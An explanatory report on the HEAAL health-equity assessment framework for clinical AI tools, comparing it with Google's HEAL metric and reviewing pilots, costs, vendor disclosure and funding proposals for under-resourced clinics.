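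HEAAL addresses this by requiring prospective evidence, gathered by using the tool and observing the results. For underdiagnosis, Kim and colleagues say the hospital must reach out to all high-risk patients and give them a diagnostic work-up. This would expose the weaker model, because testing would confirm the disease in 83 flagged people in the well-served group and only 55 in the underserved group. A silent trial alone would not, because the live records would lack the same diagnoses as the old ones.

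If a hospital tests only the patients a model flags as high-risk, it cannot know how many sick patients the model misses. The model could be right equally often when it flags people in each group, yet miss far more of the sick people in one of them. To find out, the hospital would also have to test a random sample of people the model did not flag, which costs money and would mostly involve healthy people.

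Prospective evidence is less decisive for overdiagnosis, because no test can show whether a restraint was necessary in the way a blood test can confirm kidney disease. Fewer restraints could mean better care, or that staff are leaving dangerous situations alone. Fewer child abuse reports could mean fewer wrongful family separations or more unnoticed abuse. A hospital trying to reduce restraints or reports should therefore also count injuries and missed abuse.

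Kim and colleagues worry that a hospital could also manipulate the evidence, choosing the patients or analyses that make its tool look best and turning HEAAL into a "rubber stamp". They suggest independent registries, like those for clinical trials, where hospitals would register each assessment and report their progress, so that outsiders could see if a hospital had departed from its original plan. Until such registries exist, a hospital's claim that an unfair-looking model is good for equity is best treated as a hypothesis, and the hospital should say in advance what result would prove it wrong.

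### Google's HEAL metric

Google researchers published a similarly named framework, HEAL (Health Equity Assessment of machine Learning performance), two months before HEAAL. Schaekermann and Horn (2024) explain in *HEAL* that equal performance may not be enough for equity, so the framework's score measures whether a model works better for groups whose health is already worse.

Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues (2024) define the HEAL metric in *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)*. Researchers rank the groups by their existing health and by the model's performance, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. They reverse its sign to get R, so R is positive when the model tends to perform better for groups in worse health. The metric is the probability that R is greater than zero, estimated by repeating the calculation on many random resamples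 of the test cases. It measures confidence in the direction of the pattern, so a high score does not mean that the model performs much better for the worst-off group.

Spitz and colleagues tried the metric on a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, using 5,420 cases. The model scored 80.5% across racial and ethnic groups and 92.1% across sexes, but 0.0% across age groups. For skin cancers alone, the score across age groups was 73.8%. A panel of three dermatologists supplied the reference diagnosis for each case, which avoids relying on the diagnosis a patient's usual doctor recorded but cannot account for people who never sought care.

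A developer can also raise the HEAL metric by making the model worse for the healthiest group. Schaekermann and Horn give the example of a model that performs at 75% for a disadvantaged group and 80% for an advantaged one. Lowering the advantaged group's figure to 70% improves the metric without helping anyone. They therefore recommend also requiring that no group's performance or outcomes get worse.

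They also acknowledge that HEAL cannot measure a tool's effect on health gaps, because it does not model what happens before and after someone uses the tool. In the example of the two clinics, the HEAL score would be the same whether the poorer clinic followed up 40% of its patients or all of them. HEAAL would require the hospital to look at the follow-up, but its conclusions depend much more on the hospital's choices and are harder to compare between products. A hospital could use both, with HEAL as one measure of the model and HEAAL to check whether patients get the care that the model's output calls for.

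## What have tests and pilots shown, and who can afford the work?

### Two tests at Duke

While still writing HEAAL, Kim and colleagues had people test it twice, both times on Duke's childhood sepsis model. In the first test, DIHI data scientists used the draft to analyse the model. They found repeated analyses, which led to the reordering by decision point. They also complained that when the draft said to "engage" someone, it was unclear whether that person had to agree to anything, so they asked for wording such as "seek approval from". They wanted each procedure to list the staff and resources it needed. The design researchers then added the tags for people, data and assessment domains.

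In the second test, a project manager and two data scientists from the same DIHI team worked through the revised draft and liked its new order. The project manager found the work substantial but manageable, and particularly useful for understanding gaps in algorithms. The data scientists wanted some procedures moved or reworded, and wanted guidance for users on how to interpret each result and what to do next. A clinic with no data scientists would need that guidance more than the institute that built the model.

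These tests show that skilled people close to the project could follow the instructions, but not that HEAAL narrows gaps in health or leads hospitals to better decisions about AI tools. Showing either would require a comparison between hospitals that use HEAAL and hospitals that assess tools in some other way, or at least a case in which HEAAL changed what a hospital did. Kim and colleagues describe what the testers thought of the framework but not what they learned about the sepsis model, so it is unclear whether HEAAL would have exposed the late blood tests.

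### The applications that did not appear

NewYork-Presbyterian and PCCI planned to test HEAAL more fully by applying it to the models they had presented at the 2023 workshop, and to publish their findings. In June 2024, Sendak and colleagues promised to gather such studies "in the coming months". Searches of PubMed and the wider web found no published application by either organisation or anyone else, so outsiders still have no worked example to learn from. A hospital may have used HEAAL without publishing the results.

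NewYork-Presbyterian's earlier work suggests what applying the framework could have added. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, tested the hospital's postpartum depression model two months before the HEAAL paper came out. In records from 2019, the model found recorded cases at nearly the same rate in white and non-white patients, but it flagged non-white patients only 40% as often as white patients. The team tried five corrections and chose to retrain the model without race. The share of flags that were correct rose from 48% to 70%, and the share of recorded cases found barely changed. The new model still flagged non-white patients 49% as often as white patients.

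That ratio is close to the one in the hospital's records, where non-white patients were diagnosed with postpartum depression 48% as often as white patients. Either they were depressed less often or doctors missed more of their cases, and past records cannot show which. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could perpetuate any underdiagnosis. Under HEAAL, the hospital's next step would have been to offer assessments to high-risk patients and see what clinicians found.

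Independent researchers have assessed HEAAL's contents but not its results. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed published guidance on AI governance and sorted its recommendations into seven areas. HEAAL was one of only seven documents that covered at least six of them. Another was ABCDS, a process that Duke's health system was already using to oversee 52 models when its developers described it, but no comparable count exists for HEAAL.

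Hussein and colleagues also found that existing frameworks tend to suit large academic systems and require resources that create barriers for smaller organisations. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about governance frameworks in general. They scored 19 frameworks on implementability, which includes the resources needed and the likely obstacles, and gave 17 three points or fewer out of seven.

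### Limits and warnings from HEAAL's developers

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote HEAAL for the United States and that its length may intimidate people, though they tried to offset the length with plain language. They had used it only on a tool built in-house, and nobody had validated it for generative AI.

The last two limits matter more as hospitals buy AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. A scribe does not predict a diagnosis, so there is no outcome label to check and no sensitivity to compare between groups. A hospital would need other measures, such as how often the scribe omits or garbles what patients say through an interpreter. HEAAL's early steps, which examine the health gap and the workflow, would still apply, but much of its testing would need to change.

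Kim and colleagues also give four warnings about using HEAAL, each with a suggested remedy.

**Results do not transfer between sites.** A fresh assessment at every hospital is a sound remedy, but it multiplies the cost. Some findings should apply at every site, such as who was in the vendor's training data and which outcome label the model was trained on. Hospitals could share those findings and focus their own assessments on local patients and staffing.

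**The work is costly.** HEAAL requires expertise, data systems and staff time, and Sendak and colleagues say the investment could be too large for most health systems. Kim and colleagues want central authorities such as the FDA and Medicare's administrators to support local work, with major investment in help for poorer providers. Neither group estimates the hours or dollars needed. Central support could work if it were funded, but the federal government has since moved towards requiring less of vendors and has not set up a national support programme.

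Stanford's Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI) designed an ethics review to take 30 days, to try to make it quick enough for routine use. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*, the lab's findings feed into a broader evaluation of tools proposed for Stanford's hospitals, and the developers of the process hope smaller institutions can use it too.

A 30-day review is much easier to fit into a purchase than HEAAL, which continues until the hospital retires the tool. But the review ends before anyone can see whether patients get the follow-up they need. It also relies on scarce staff, whom a small clinic might find harder to spare than the time. *Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools* (Mello, 2024) describes the Stanford group that evaluates AI tools as made up of ethicists, data scientists and physicians.

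A hospital that uses HEAAL spends more on adopting a tool than one that skips the equity work, and nobody reimburses the extra expense. Kim and colleagues fear that hospitals worried about discrimination will avoid AI altogether, even when it could help. They suggest paying more for products that a rigorous HEAAL assessment has shown to advance equity objectives.

*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan already gives health systems incentives to use high-value AI tools. Paying for evidence on equity would be harder because results do not transfer between hospitals, so an insurer would need evidence from each one and someone to check it. Hospitals would also have to pay for the assessment before receiving the bonus, which would favor the richest. A grant to poorer hospitals at the start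 would avoid that problem.

**HEAAL could become a rubber stamp.** To prevent this, Kim and colleagues propose a public registry of assessments. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes technology companies, already runs a registry of AI products. The completed example in CHAI's *Applied Model Card* describes Aidoc's software for detecting bleeding inside the skull. An entry like this describes a product for buyers, whereas the registry Kim and colleagues want would show what each hospital planned to test and whether it did so.

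Clinical trial registries work partly because leading journals refuse to publish unregistered trials and US law requires many trials to be registered. Hospitals face no similar pressure to register AI assessments, and a public record of bias could be used against them in court. HAIP had to promise confidentiality to get hospitals to discuss these problems. A voluntary registry would probably attract the hospitals that need the least oversight. A registry would be more likely to work if Medicare or a large insurer paid extra to hospitals that registered.

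### Five sites in the Practice Network

HAIP has tested one way to help providers that lack money and expertise. In 2024 it launched the Practice Network, a 12-month programme funded by philanthropy, and chose five organisations through a competitive application. Four were community health centres: San Ysidro Health in California, North Country HealthCare in Arizona, the Health Center of Southeast Texas, and the Community-University Health Care Center in Minnesota. The fifth was WakeMed, a community hospital system in North Carolina.

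Each site chose its own project. North Country and the Texas centre chose AI scribes, and San Ysidro chose software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. The Healthcare IT News article *5 under-resourced health centers tackle AI’s challenges together* (Andrea Fox, June 2025) lists the other two projects as a model that predicts missed appointments and a sepsis warning. Both came from the vendors of the sites' record systems. The sepsis warning was probably WakeMed's, because WakeMed was the only hospital system in the group.

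HAIP staff met with each site several times a month to help it compare products, negotiate with vendors and design pilots, as Sendak explains in an interview, *Executive Insights*. The sites could also ask experts from the Mayo Clinic and the law firm DLA Piper questions at monthly office hours, and they had mentors at Kaiser Permanente.

None of the published accounts of the programme mentions any site using HEAAL. They describe HAIP's eight decision points and 31 general guides. HAIP and its partners presented HEAAL to safety-net providers at an event described in Center for Care Innovations' *Navigating the AI Landscape for the Health Care Safety Net*, but that shows only that some providers heard about it. The no-show project would have been a good test of HEAAL, because clinics can use a no-show model either to double-book patients or to help them attend.

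About 12% of San Ysidro's patients have diabetes, and only 47% of those patients get the recommended eye screening, according to *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI* (Stewart, 2025). The software would let primary care clinics do the screening, so patients would not need a separate visit to a specialist. San Ysidro's earlier attempt to adopt AI had failed. "We were not ready. It wasn't the vendor, it was us," said Sonia Tucker, its vice president for population health. Before trying again, San Ysidro worked on its culture, persuaded its chief executive and set up rules for managing AI and data.

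North Country had more basic difficulties. It runs 13 small health centres across northern Arizona, where some clinicians had already begun using free AI products on their own. Jennifer Cortes, the physician leading the scribe project, told Fierce Healthcare in *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* that clinics had trouble connecting to the internet almost daily. The vendor was ending support for their version of the record system, and moving to a new one would take about a year. The chief information officer and the compliance director had both left since the work with HAIP began. When staff tried to write rules for AI, they found that their general rules for managing data were not in good order and had to work on those first.

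A hospital could read all of HEAAL and still be unable to apply it, because much of the framework depends on having someone who can extract patient records, analyse them and keep a tool running. North Country could not take that for granted.

Going without AI can also hurt clinics. Sendak told Healthcare Dive that new doctors may prefer an employer that offers an AI scribe, which makes hiring even harder for safety-net clinics. If he is right, a clinic that waits until it can afford a full equity assessment could lose doctors, which would also harm its patients.

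The programme has not yet shown whether its help improved care. In October 2025 Gulamali and colleagues said an independent evaluation was under way but had no findings to share. The five sites won their places in a competition, so they are likely to be more motivated than most. Sendak told Fierce Healthcare that the country has about 1,600 community health centres and over 6,000 hospitals, and that he thinks at least 90% of them lack the expertise, infrastructure and access to the best products.

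### Questions for vendors

For hospitals that buy their AI, HAIP has written the AI Vendor Disclosure Framework, a free list of information to request before signing a contract. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* describes its five parts:

- what the tool does, and whom it affects
- how well it performs, including possible biases, risks and its regulatory status
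- how the vendor protects, checks, reuses and keeps data
- what installing and running the tool will require, including the total cost
- what support, monitoring and maintenance the vendor will provide afterwards

Sendak, who helped develop the list, argues that model cards, the short summaries some vendors provide, help clinicians use a tool but give buyers too little information. The list could partly replace the federal disclosures that are about to end, and the answers would help a hospital carry out HEAAL's procedures on training data and bias.

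But a vendor can refuse to answer. A large hospital group can make disclosure a condition of a valuable contract, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever its record vendor offers. Sendak has also said that small organisations lack purchasing power. The list would help small clinics more if many of them bought together, or if large buyers published the answers they received. A clinic also needs someone who can understand the answers, and a vendor's figures cannot show how the tool will perform on the clinic's own patients.

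### The case Sendak made to the Senate

On 8 February 2024, three months before the HEAAL paper came out, Sendak asked the Senate Finance Committee for rules and money. In his *Written Testimony* (Sendak, 2024), he proposed that Medicare could require hospitals to adopt safeguards like HAIP's as a condition of taking part in the programme. Few hospitals can afford to lose Medicare patients, so they would be under strong pressure to comply.

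He warned, however, that safeguards would help only the few organisations already able to use AI. For the rest, he asked for three kinds of investment:

- a national hub-and-spoke network, in which centres with AI expertise (the hubs) would support smaller providers (the spokes)
- technology, separate from record systems, that would let a site test and monitor many AI products at once
- training for clinical, technical and operational leaders

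His model was the federal effort to spread electronic health records, which paid for 62 regional extension centres to help providers with few resources. Gulamali and colleagues report that by 2014, 89% of the providers that took part had adopted all or part of an electronic record system, compared with 58% of those that did not. But providers that sought help may have been keener to adopt the records anyway, and the government was also paying providers to adopt them.

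The comparison with AI is also weaker because the centres' main task was to get record systems adopted, and a clinic had mostly succeeded once its system was running. An AI tool needs continued checking after a clinic adopts it, and sometimes the right decision is not to adopt it. Gulamali and colleagues, including Sendak, accept this and want AI support programmes to measure safe and effective use rather than adoption alone. They say long-term public funding may be necessary.

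They also stress the order of events more than the testimony did. They argue that if regulators require local testing before poorer providers have help, those providers will be unable to use AI at all. Imposing a Medicare condition too early could therefore widen the gap Sendak wants to close. Paying for the support network first and phasing in the requirement later would be safer, though the hospitals would face little pressure to test in the meantime.

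In October 2025 the group was still calling for public money. It suggested that states could act if federal coordination proved politically impossible. HAIP was also working with two foundations on a support programme for safety-net providers in California. CHAI has a similar idea and, according to Fierce Healthcare, plans to use existing networks of community health centres as hubs and to vet the vendors that serve them.

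### Vega Health

Sendak is also pursuing a commercial answer through his company, Vega Health, which launched in October 2025. It aims to offer a marketplace of AI products that have proved safe and effective in real use. In June 2026 it made a deal with PCCI, the HAIP founding member that supplied one of HEAAL's case studies.

Sendak had complained for years before Vega about the problem the company addresses. He told the Senate that a market failure was keeping AI developers from selling their products efficiently, and that Duke's institute had already helped start four companies to sell AI built there. He now has a financial interest in his views on what hospitals need, because hospitals that struggle to assess products themselves are likely customers for a marketplace that does some of the assessment.

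That interest also complicates his position at HAIP, which kept AI vendors out of its workshop and advises hospitals on what to ask them. HAIP could reduce the conflict by not involving him in any advice that might affect Vega's sales.

Vega could save a small clinic time by removing weak products from the list it has to consider. But by HEAAL's reasoning, a tool's success at one hospital does not show that it will advance equity at the next. A clinic that buys through the marketplace would still need to check which of its patients the tool misses and have enough staff to help those it identifies.
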